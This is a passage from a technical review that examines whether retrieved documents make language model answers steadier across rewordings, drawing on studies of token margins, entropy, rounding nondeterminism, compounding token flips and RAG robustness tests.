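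| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.12* | −1.79 | −1.27 | 14.38* |
| Llama4-17B | 5.36* | −2.85 | 2.14* | 8.45* |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.53* | 0.97 | −0.66 | 12.22* |

Likelihood rose significantly in seven of the twelve model-dataset pairs, but in none of the three on Natural Questions. Yeh and Li tested only for a rise, but Llama's t-statistic of −2.85 on Natural Questions is far enough below zero that a two-sided test would very probably have found a significant fall. The table doesn't show how much likelihood rose, because a t-statistic depends on the number of questions and the spread of the differences as well as their average size.

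Yeh and Li tested only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the supplied text. This makes the comparison fair, but it probably excludes the answers with the most room to become steadier. Razavi and colleagues found that when a model answered the original wording correctly, it usually got most of the rewordings right too.

Yeh and Li also examined the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, from which it computes the first token of its answer. Adding relevant documents to the prompt changed this state only a little. A single relevant document also kept the state fairly stable when they added three unhelpful ones. On TriviaQA questions that Gemma could answer from memory, its accuracy was 90.4% with one relevant document, 87.7% with three random documents added, and 82.6% with three distracting ones added instead. This suggests that a search could return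 somewhat different documents for a reworded question without much harm, as long as a relevant one is still among them, but Yeh and Li did not reword the questions.

Relevant documents helped less when the model did not already know the answer. With a relevant document in the prompt, Gemma still answered 27.8% of such TriviaQA questions wrongly and declined to answer another 7.0%. To explain this, Yeh and Li point to the model's later layers (the later stages of its computation), where the internal state with a relevant document moved back towards the state without one. They interpret this as the model's own knowledge regaining influence over the answer.

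### Refusals caused by unhelpful documents

Random documents changed the model's internal state far more than relevant ones did and often led the model to decline to answer. This happened mainly after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. The next table shows how Gemma3-27B handled TriviaQA questions it could answer correctly without documents.

| Version | Document | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
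|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Before instruction tuning | Distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Before instruction tuning | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| After instruction tuning | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| After instruction tuning | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| After instruction tuning | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

The tuned Llama4 model was less extreme. It declined 58.8% of the equivalent questions when given a random document and answered 38.7% correctly.

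Refusals can inflate measured consistency. If Gemma refused 97.6% of the time under every wording, and the scorer counted all refusals as the same answer, its consistency would be at least 95%. The random document would then seem to have made the model very consistent, even though it had stopped the model from giving answers it could otherwise give. Researchers who compare consistency with and without documents therefore need to report refusals separately.

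### Entropy and top-choice probability on medical questions

An older experiment, from December 2024, comes closer to measuring the margin because its questions were multiple-choice. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 2,206 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical questions with four options each. Instead of having the models write answers, the researchers took the probability of each option, rescaled the four to sum to one, and counted the most probable option as the answer.

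They measured confidence by the probability of the top option and by entropy. Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and reaches its maximum, 1.39 for four options, when all are equally likely. The helpful document was the dataset's explanation of the correct answer. In the unhelpful condition, the model received three documents from unrelated questions. The figures below are for documents placed before the question.

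| Model | Documents | Entropy, right answers | Entropy, wrong answers | Top-option probability, right answers | Top-option probability, wrong answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | None | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 51.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | Helpful | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 86.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | Unrelated | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 60.5 |
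| Qwen2.5-72B | Helpful | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Unrelated | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 45.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | None | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 38.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | Helpful | 1.12 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 72.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | Unrelated | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 32.1 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | None | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 38.1 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Helpful | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 32.7 |
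| PMC-Llama 13B | Unrelated | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 27.0 |

A high probability for the top option guarantees a wide margin, measured as the difference in natural log probability between the top two options. If the top option has probability 0.98, the runner-up has at most 0.02, so the margin is at least 3.9. At 0.62, the margin could be as small as 0.49. At 0.42, no meaningful margin is guaranteed, since the runner-up could have 0.41.

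With the helpful document, the probability of the top option on correctly answered questions rose for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and fell for two. It fell sharply for PMC-Llama, a model with extra training on medical text. It also fell for Llama-3.1 70B, whose accuracy dropped from 59.0% to 20.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, whether the documents were helpful or unrelated. That looks more like a problem with the prompt format than a reaction to the content.

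The documents changed which questions the models got right, so each row's correct answers come from a different set of questions. This difference may explain part of the rise in confidence. Yeh and Li's matched comparison avoids this problem.

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents do little to raise confidence. Phi-3.5 is a clear exception: unrelated documents left its accuracy at about 52% but raised the probability of its top option from 0.62 to 0.90 on right answers and from 0.51 to 0.80 on wrong ones. With unrelated documents, Qwen2.5-72B lost 15 points of accuracy and became more confident in its wrong answers. If wider margins do make answers steadier, irrelevant text could steady both right and wrong answers.

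### Text that contradicts the model

A document can also narrow the margin if it supports a different answer than the model would give from memory. Suppose a model prefers answer A to answer B by a margin of 2, and a document that states B moves the difference by 1.8 towards B. The model still answers A, but its margin is now 0.2, so a typo that shifts the difference by another 0.5 towards B changes the answer. Without the document, the same typo would not have changed it. A document that moved the difference by 5 would make the model answer B with a margin of 3, which is wider than the original margin.

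In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed each question with the same assertion of an alternative answer, repeated up to 1,000 times, and tracked the difference between the logits of the asserted answer and the original one. They proved that in an idealised model with unlimited room for text, this difference approaches a limit that depends on the question. Enough repetition will change the model's answer if the asserted answer has the higher logit at that limit, but no amount will if the original does.

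In tests on six models of up to seven billion parameters, an estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether the preference would change in about 80% to 86% of cases on average. Repeating a claim therefore does not widen the margin indefinitely, and if five retrieved pages make the same statement, the last four may add little. But real documents also contain evidence, which may move the logits further than repetition alone.

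### Whole-answer likelihood is not a margin

Yeh and Li's measure averages over every token in an answer, so it can hide a narrow margin at the token that determines the answer. Suppose the answer is a four-token name. The first token has probability 0.45, and the other three have 0.99 each because the rest of the name is nearly certain once the model has started it. The average likelihood per token (the geometric mean) is 0.81. A second answer, with four tokens of 0.80 each, averages 0.80. The first answer scores slightly higher, even though another token could have probability 0.44 at its opening position, while every token in the second answer has a margin of at least 1.39.

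Filler also distorts the average. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) includes a case in which a model's average entropy was higher when it answered correctly with the right passage than when it answered wrongly without the passage. The wrong answer repeated part of the question, and those easily predicted words lowered its average.

Likelihood also depends on how an answer is phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options of multiple-choice questions, and a model chose "The mountain was submerged" over the original option, "The mountain was covered by water". A document might therefore raise an answer's likelihood by supplying a more natural phrase for it, without increasing the model's confidence in the fact.

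Measuring the margin at the first token avoids the averaging, but that token may be uninformative, like the "The" that opened T0_3B's answer. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid both problems because the model can answer with a single letter. But their results may not apply to questions that models answer in sentences. For those questions, researchers would have to find the token where the competing answers diverge and measure the margin there.

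### Confident answers that are wrong

Supplied text can also make confidence a poor guide to correctness. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) gave three models of seven to nine billion parameters five retrieved passages per question and tested whether perplexity, which is Yeh and Li's average turned into a measure of uncertainty, could identify the wrong answers. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance level. Across six datasets, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 for Gemma2-9B, from 0.57 to 0.71 for Mistral-7B and from 0.60 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's lowest score came on questions about things that do not exist.

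Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a trustworthy document. They illustrate the rules with a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford. The last row extends that example to the fifth rule.

| Answer without the document | Answer with the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should |
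|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Wembley | Wembley | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Supports the new answer | Fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Contradicts the new answer | Rise |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Has no bearing on it | Stay about the same |

They tested existing methods, some based on token probabilities and others on how much sampled answers differ. These methods satisfied two of the five rules and usually broke the other three. If the 2023 argument held for supplied text in general, uncertainty would fall in every row, and users would have no warning in the second and fourth rows that the document disagreed with the answer.

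The claim about prompt sensitivity could still be true, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording. But a system that gains consistency by becoming more confident in its mistakes is arguably worse than one whose answers vary, because the variation gives a careful user a reason to check.

### Whether wide margins prevent flips

The clearest evidence that narrow margins between the top two tokens flip first comes from tests that leave the prompt unchanged. Servers often process several prompts together in a batch, which slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares 32,640 prediction steps of a small Qwen model run alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, all with margins below 0.05. About 96% of the 1,405 steps with margins that narrow still kept the same token. Running the same text alone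 a second time changed nothing.

Compressing a model to save memory can also change its top token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how often a given change in the probabilities does this. On text written by models, this rate rose almost in a straight line with the share of tokens whose margin, the gap between the top two tokens, was below 1 (a correlation of 0.991). On natural text, the rate was well below that line, so the margin alone did not determine how many top tokens changed.

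These perturbations are tiny compared with the effect of rewording a question. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports that lower numerical precision typically changes each logit by about 0.026. A paraphrase can shift the logits hundreds of times as much, and the size of the shift can vary widely between questions. Whether wide margins protect against rewording therefore needs to be tested separately.

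In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave three models questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, using twelve prompt templates and no supplied documents. The templates varied the instructions, for example by assigning the model a role or adding an emotional appeal. For each question, they compared every pair of templates and recorded the share of pairs in which one template led to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. A question that a model got right under eleven templates and wrong under one scored 0.17. All three models were most confident on the questions with the lowest scores, with confidence measured as the average probability of the top token.

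This supports the link between confidence and steadiness, with some reservations. The score treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The confidence figure is an average over the same twelve prompts that produced the changes, so it does not show that confidence under one wording predicts whether the answer will change under another. Top-token probability also does not determine the margin. A top token at 0.40 has a margin of 0.13 if the second token is at 0.35, but 1.39 if six other tokens are at 0.10 each.

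Zhuo and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, and that the first example reduced it most. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell noticeably even though accuracy hardly improved. The examples are supplied text that stays the same across templates, so this is modest evidence that fixed text can make answers more stable without adding the facts they require. But worked examples also show the model what format to use, which a retrieved document usually does not.

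*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) describes a decoding method that subtracts a penalty for sensitivity from each candidate's probability before choosing. The method did better than greedy decoding on some tasks, mainly with the plainest prompt. This suggests that probability does not contain all the useful information about sensitivity, since otherwise the penalty should not have helped.

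More direct evidence comes from medical models that answer questions about images. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) measured entropy under one wording and used it to predict whether paraphrasing would change the answer. When an answer that changed was paired at random with one that did not, the changed answer had higher entropy about 82% of the time. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of answers cut the share that changed from 12.1% to 5.7%. Confidence was therefore useful, but the more confident answers still changed at almost half the original rate.

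The image in these tests is comparable to a fixed document because it stays the same however the user words the question. But before the researchers trained the model to be more consistent, paraphrasing the question still changed 74% of its predictions on one set of chest X-rays, even though its accuracy was 78.7%.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a paraphrase shifted the margin between "yes" and "no" by 9.375 logits, more than three times the open-book margin in the invented example above. Asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the model favoured "yes" by 8.75, or odds of about 6,300 to 1. Asked "Is pleural fluid present?", it favoured "no" by 0.625. The case comes from a collection of answers that had flipped, so it is presumably not typical, but a document that widened the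 original margin by half a logit would not have prevented this flip.

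## How one changed token can alter the rest of an answer

Language models are autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on all the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. If two runs on the same question first differ at the eleventh token, the model's probabilities differ from the twelfth on, and it may choose differently again. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state. The model is likely to name Queen Elizabeth if it has written "The current year is 2021", but King Charles if it has written 2024.

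Kokaia and colleagues relied on this "cascading change" in their argument but did not record where answers diverged.

### The compounding formula

In the simplest model, as long as the two runs have matched so far, each new token has an independent probability f of differing. The chance that all n tokens match is then (1−f)^n. For a 100-token answer with an f of 1%, that is 0.99^100, or 37%. If supplied text cut f to 0.2%, the chance would more than double, to 82%.

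| Tokens in the answer | All match if f is 1% | All match if f is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

Answer length matters as much as the flip rate f. If adding context made flips five times rarer but answers five times longer, complete matches would be no more common than before. This could happen in practice, since T0_3B's answer about Martin Luther King Jr. was much longer with context.

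The formula uses the same f for every token, which is unrealistic. Variation in f within a single answer makes little difference. If ten of the 100 tokens each flip 10% of the time and the other 90 never do, the average is still 1%, and the chance of a complete match is 0.9^10, or 35%. Variation between questions matters more. If f is 2% for half the questions and zero for the rest, about 13% of the answers in the first half and all of those in the second will match, or 57% overall.

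### Rounding errors as a test of the formula

The cleanest way to test the formula is to run the same prompt twice with slightly different arithmetic, so that the prompt cannot explain any difference between the answers. Such arithmetic differences occur in normal use because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The order can depend on the type of processor and on how many prompts a server handles at once. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. With software whose arithmetic does not depend on the number of prompts handled at once, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

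Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, gave different outputs across these set-ups for over 90% of a set of mathematics problems. In a 32-bit format, which rounds far more finely, it did so for 2.2%. At one point where the outputs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

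*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured f directly. It ran the same prompt in batches of different sizes, compared each run with a fixed reference run, and counted tokens only up to and including the first difference, as the formula requires. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, 0.3% to 1.3% of these tokens flipped.

Before the flip, the model's stored record of the text differed from the reference by a small, steady amount. At the flip, the difference in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B jumped more than fortyfold. For four of the models, the researchers then replaced the stored record with the reference version only at the tokens where the runs split. Every answer then matched the reference exactly, after an average of between 0.9 and 2.4 replacements per answer. This result is good evidence for the cascade because it traces all the later differences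 to one or two tokens.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* gives enough figures to check the formula. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in two ways, one of which penalized narrow top-two margins. They compared 256 answers generated alone with answers to the same prompts generated in batches of 32. The third and fourth rows below are calculated from the others, assuming the flips were counted across all the tokens in those answers.

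| | Ordinary training | Penalty for narrow margins |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 119 | 121 |
| f | 0.65% | 0.41% |
| Answers that should differ, by the formula | 54% | 39% |
| Answers that did differ | 53.8% | 38.1% |

The fit is very close. The experiment also supports the link between margins and steadier answers, since changing the margins reduced the number of splits. But the penalty widened only the narrow margins, raising the 5th percentile from 0.375 to 0.5. Answers became steadier even though the median margin fell slightly, from 6.25 to 6.0, and the widest margins shrank too. The penalty also reduced accuracy, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

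The formula is less accurate on a more varied set of questions. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran a small Qwen3 model with and without a method that speeds up generation by checking several guessed tokens at once, which changes the rounding. On 60 questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, 147 of 7,552 tokens flipped, an f of 1.9%. With about 126 tokens per answer, the formula predicts that 8% of answers would stay identical, but 20% did. The flips were probably concentrated in some answers, as in the half-and-half example above. The same model's answers changed for 41% of arithmetic problems and 78% of science questions, and near-ties were about twice as common in the science answers.

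New wording stays in the prompt and can shift the probabilities at every step, so f should be higher than with rounding, and flips should be less independent. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares exact repeats of a prompt with altered versions at temperature zero. For gpt-4o-mini, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 for repeats and 0.57 for altered prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 0.09 and 0.27. An experimenter who rewords prompts without also repeating the originals may therefore blame the wording for some differences that would have appeared anyway.

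### Which tokens change the answer

Many changed tokens alter only the phrasing. To find the ones that change the final answer, Bigelow and colleagues started with GPT-3.5's greedy answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they tried up to ten of the most likely alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. This used about a million tokens per question. They then looked for positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

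One question from HotpotQA required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Among continuations started before the 34th token, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. In its next step, the model wrongly placed Sara in the film in the question, and it did not correct itself.

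The researchers found at least one such fork in 32% of the HotpotQA answers, 43% of answers on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), and 27% and 30% on two sets of mathematics problems. The rate was highest, at 63%, on a task of joining the last letters of names, and lowest, at zero, on a task of tracking whether a coin had been flipped. Most answers on most tasks therefore had no detectable fork, but forks could appear in unexpected places. In one mathematics problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

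A token is not necessarily a fork just because the model is uncertain about it. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model hesitating between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same result. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) attributes up to 41% of the most uncertain positions in written reasoning to connecting phrases. But some uncertain positions do carry content. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of the forks in answers to competition mathematics problems came during or just after a key step. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, digits were eight times as common among tokens that flipped between two 16-bit formats as among tokens overall.

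### Different text, same answer

Two runs can produce different text and still reach the same answer. The next table compares how often two runs produced identical text with how often they had the same outcome. The first two rows come from *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. The last comes from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), which, as a control, ran a retrieval-augmented system twice on each of 147 prompts without changing the prompt between runs.

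| Model and task | Difference between runs | Identical text | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, arithmetic problems | Number format | 41% | 58% (same final number) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming problems | Number format | 26% | 98% (same test result) |
| RAG system, fact checking | Sampling at temperature 0.1 | 88% | 99% (both right or both wrong) |

Programs can differ in variable names and comments and still do the same thing, which explains the large gap in the second row. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports the same pattern with a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote between six and eleven versions of the code in each experiment, and all of them were correct. In Khan and Kumar R's tests on science questions, the chosen option changed in only 2 of 192 pairs of differing answers. Some of those answers may have named the option before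 their wording diverged, so the later text could not affect it.

Differences in wording are less often harmless in arithmetic. Of every 100 TinyLlama answers, 59 diverged, and only 17 of those still reached the same number. On the same kind of problem, Qwen2.5-3B solved 9 of 100 problems only in one format and 10 only in the other, so 19 answers switched between right and wrong even though its accuracy was nearly the same in both formats (27% and 28%). Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems, and just 2% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

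Long reasoning could make results either more or less stable. It gives a model more tokens that can change, and models trained to reason had 10 to 15 points less identical text across number formats than ordinary models of the same size. Yuan and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 competition problems, each worth 3.3 points, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the twelve set-ups. On 500 other problems the standard deviation was only about 1 point, even though over 90% of the texts differed. Some of that stability may come from gains and losses cancelling out. But reasoning also lets a model notice a mistake before it answers, so its answers can vary less from run to run even when its reasoning varies more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text, reasoning made gpt-4.1's results steadier.

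### Whether errors grow exponentially with length

The compounding formula is best known from AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1−e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) similarly argues that a model cannot take back an early error and that the resulting distortion grows exponentially.

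Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that models write coherent text over many pages and often correct themselves, which would be hard to explain if every token carried the same risk. They divide an answer's tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the remaining n−k, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

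They cite a measurement showing that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates.

The reply depends on the number of key tokens, k, growing more slowly than the answer's length, n, or levelling off. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, the accuracy predicted by the formula still decays exponentially, only more slowly. If there are always ten key tokens, each fails 10% of the time, and the other tokens never fail, an answer is right 35% of the time whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slow growth as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

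*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) takes an intermediate position. In its formal analysis, errors add up, but an answer drifts only when the model has committed to a meaning and can no longer get from it to the intended one.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating identical text and correct answers as the same thing. Text does seem to diverge roughly exponentially, at least over short stretches. In Khan and Kumar R's main test, 32% of outputs had split by the 64th token. If f were constant, 54% would have split by the 128th, but 60% had, so there was no sign of levelling off. Correctness need not follow the same curve, because in some tasks most splits don't make the answer wrong. Long answers will therefore appear very sensitive to prompt changes in a study that compares texts word for word, but may appear much less sensitive in one that compares final answers.

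### Short answers and supplied text

Compounding hardly matters when the answer is a name or a date. For a three-token answer, cutting f from 1% to 0.2% raises the chance of a complete match from 97.0% to 99.4%. Supplied text can still make such an answer more stable by widening the margin at the token that decides it, but then the benefit comes from that token alone. Compounding matters more for answers of a paragraph or longer, and *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports lower consistency for long answers.

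In longer answers, a document would presumably help most at forks that depend on a fact. A page with Mia Sara's year of birth might well have kept GPT-3.5 from naming her at the 34th token. It would have less effect on a choice between "know" and "have", so two open-book answers could agree on the facts and still diverge early in wording. A document could also create new forks if it mentions several plausible answers.

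No published experiment appears to have compared where runs diverge with and without supplied text, so this step of the argument is untested for retrieval. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that 88% of texts were identical, which shows that a system with retrieved passages can be fairly steady when the prompt stays the same. But the paper reports no closed-book runs for comparison, and the low temperature or the nature of the task could explain the result just as well as the passages.

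## Experiments in which every wording comes with the same documents

The cleanest way to test the 2023 argument is to ask a model each question in several wordings, once from memory and once with the same documents for every wording. Since only the wording changes, if the answers vary less with the documents, the difference must come from how the model uses the text.

Testing whether documents make answers less sensitive to wording requires runs both with and without them. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that open-book accuracy alone cannot establish whether a correct answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. The same is true of consistency, since a model that gives the same answer to every wording with a document might also do so without it. The fixed-document results in *Improving Consistency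 in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, for example, would need closed-book runs for comparison.

### Typos, tone, redundancy and ambiguity

Perçin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B closed-book and in the oracle setting, where every wording of a question came with the same relevant documents. They used about 1,500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 378 from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question to be more formal, to include redundant information, or to be ambiguous. A program added typos to 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Each question had five versions of every kind.

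| Change to the question | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Fell sharply | Mostly recovered, especially with 10% of words altered |
| Ambiguity | Fell | Fell |
| Redundancy, general questions | Changed little, and sometimes rose for Llama | Changed little |
| Redundancy, biomedical questions | Fell sharply | Fell sharply |
| Formal tone | Rose or fell, depending on model and dataset | Rose or fell, depending on model and dataset |

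The typo result is good evidence for the 2023 argument. The right documents normally raise accuracy, so a smaller absolute drop from that higher starting point is also a smaller relative drop. But Perçin and colleagues published these accuracies only as graphs, so the exact size of the recovery is hard to determine. They also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

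The ambiguity result is weaker evidence because these rewordings could change what was asked. GPT-4o was told to make the question "unclear to answer", and one of its methods was to replace a specific word such as "rapper" with a general one such as "artist".

The redundant versions also added information to the questions. One turned the eight-word question about the Cannes film festival into 42 words that mentioned film-makers, the festival's fame and the city's location in France. Such facts can act as hints, which may be why Llama's closed-book accuracy sometimes rose. The reason redundancy did so much harm on biomedical questions is less clear, but the extra medical terms may have drawn the models towards the wrong part of a document.

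### Why documents repair typos but not ambiguity

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that language models generally do worse on misspelt text. Documents probably help because they contain the correct spellings of the names and terms that the typo damaged. Suppose someone types "Who designed the Sydnwy Ooera House?" A closed-book model reads the misspelt name as unfamiliar tokens and has to work out which building it refers to before it can recall the architect, Jørn Utzon. An open-book model has a passage with "Sydney Opera House" spelt correctly, close to Utzon's name. In the oracle setting, every document is about the right subject, so "Who designed" may be enough to find the answer even if the model cannot decipher the name.

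If this is right, documents help partly by reducing the typo's effect on the token probabilities, not only by widening the top-two margin as Kokaia and colleagues proposed. Perçin and colleagues did not measure either quantity, but the explanation fits their finding that recovery was better with 10% of words altered than with 25%. Altering more words makes it more likely that one of them is a word like "designed", which picks out one fact among the several in the passage.

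*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) offers some indirect support. The models' average accuracy was 0.609 on the original questions, and nearly every kind of typing error lowered it. But replacing a word with a homophone lowered accuracy by only 0.004 on average, even though the new word could mean something quite different. The paper suggests that the surrounding text in the prompt may have preserved enough information. A relevant document would provide much more such text.

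A document cannot resolve an ambiguous question in the same way, because the missing information is what the user meant. If a user asks about the "artist" and the passage describes a song by a rapper and a singer, both fit the word, and nothing in the passage shows which one the user meant.

### The same questions with a real retriever

Perçin and colleagues also ran complete RAG systems, with a separate search for each altered question. They combined the three models with four retriever set-ups. The table gives the recall of two of them, BGE (which compares numerical representations of meaning) and BM25 (which matches words). Recall is the percentage of the relevant documents that appeared among the five returned.

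| Dataset and retriever | Original | Redundancy | Formal tone | Ambiguity | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
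| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

On Natural Questions, the accuracy of the complete systems rose and fell with the retriever's recall. Typos that did little harm when the model had the right documents became harmful again, because the retriever found fewer of those documents for mistyped questions. On BioASQ, however, redundant wording lowered BGE's recall by only three points, yet the accuracy of the complete systems fell considerably, as would be expected if such wording confuses the model even when it has the right documents. On the original BioASQ questions, Llama's accuracy was 0.71 with the right documents and 0.61 with those that BGE found.

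The researchers then tested whether results from the separate parts could predict which questions the complete system would get wrong after they were altered. For each altered question, they calculated the change in recall, closed-book accuracy, oracle accuracy and the complete system's accuracy. For Llama with BGE, the correlations between the change in the complete system's accuracy and the other three changes ranged from 0.03 to 0.40. On Natural Questions with 25% typos, the correlation was 0.40 for recall and 0.03 for oracle accuracy. On BioASQ with redundant wording, it was 0.05 for recall and 0.35 for oracle accuracy.

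These correlations are weak. Even at 0.40, changes in recall account for only about 16% of the variation in the complete system's changes, and the highest figure for any combination of model and retriever was 0.47. For closed-book accuracy, the Llama and BGE figures never exceeded 0.23, so a closed-book test of sensitivity poorly predicts which questions will cause problems for the same model in a RAG system.

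Llama also processed some wordings differently even when the documents were identical. Perçin and colleagues recorded the model's final-layer internal state at the end of each BioASQ prompt and plotted the states in two dimensions. Redundant and ambiguous wordings, which also lowered accuracy on BioASQ, produced more scattered states than the original questions, even in the oracle setting. But Perçin and colleagues did not plot the states for closed-book prompts, so the documents may still have reduced the scatter. Different internal states can also lead to the same answer.

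### Six wordings with and without the passage

*MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025) compared the answers to different wordings of each question. It used SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about particular Wikipedia passages. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote five rewordings of each question and answered all six versions, with the passage in one experiment and without it in another. The results below are for the roughly 5,850 validation questions. The sixth row is the difference between the fifth and the fourth.

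| Measure | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording (%) | 25.4 | 95.2 |
| Correct on average across wordings (%) | 22.9 | 90.6 |
| Agreement between wordings beyond chance (maximum 100) | 64.6 | 79.3 |
| Correct under every wording (%) | 10.2 | 74.5 |
| Correct under at least one wording (%) | 37.9 | 98.8 |
| Correct under some wordings and wrong under others (%) | 27.7 | 24.3 |

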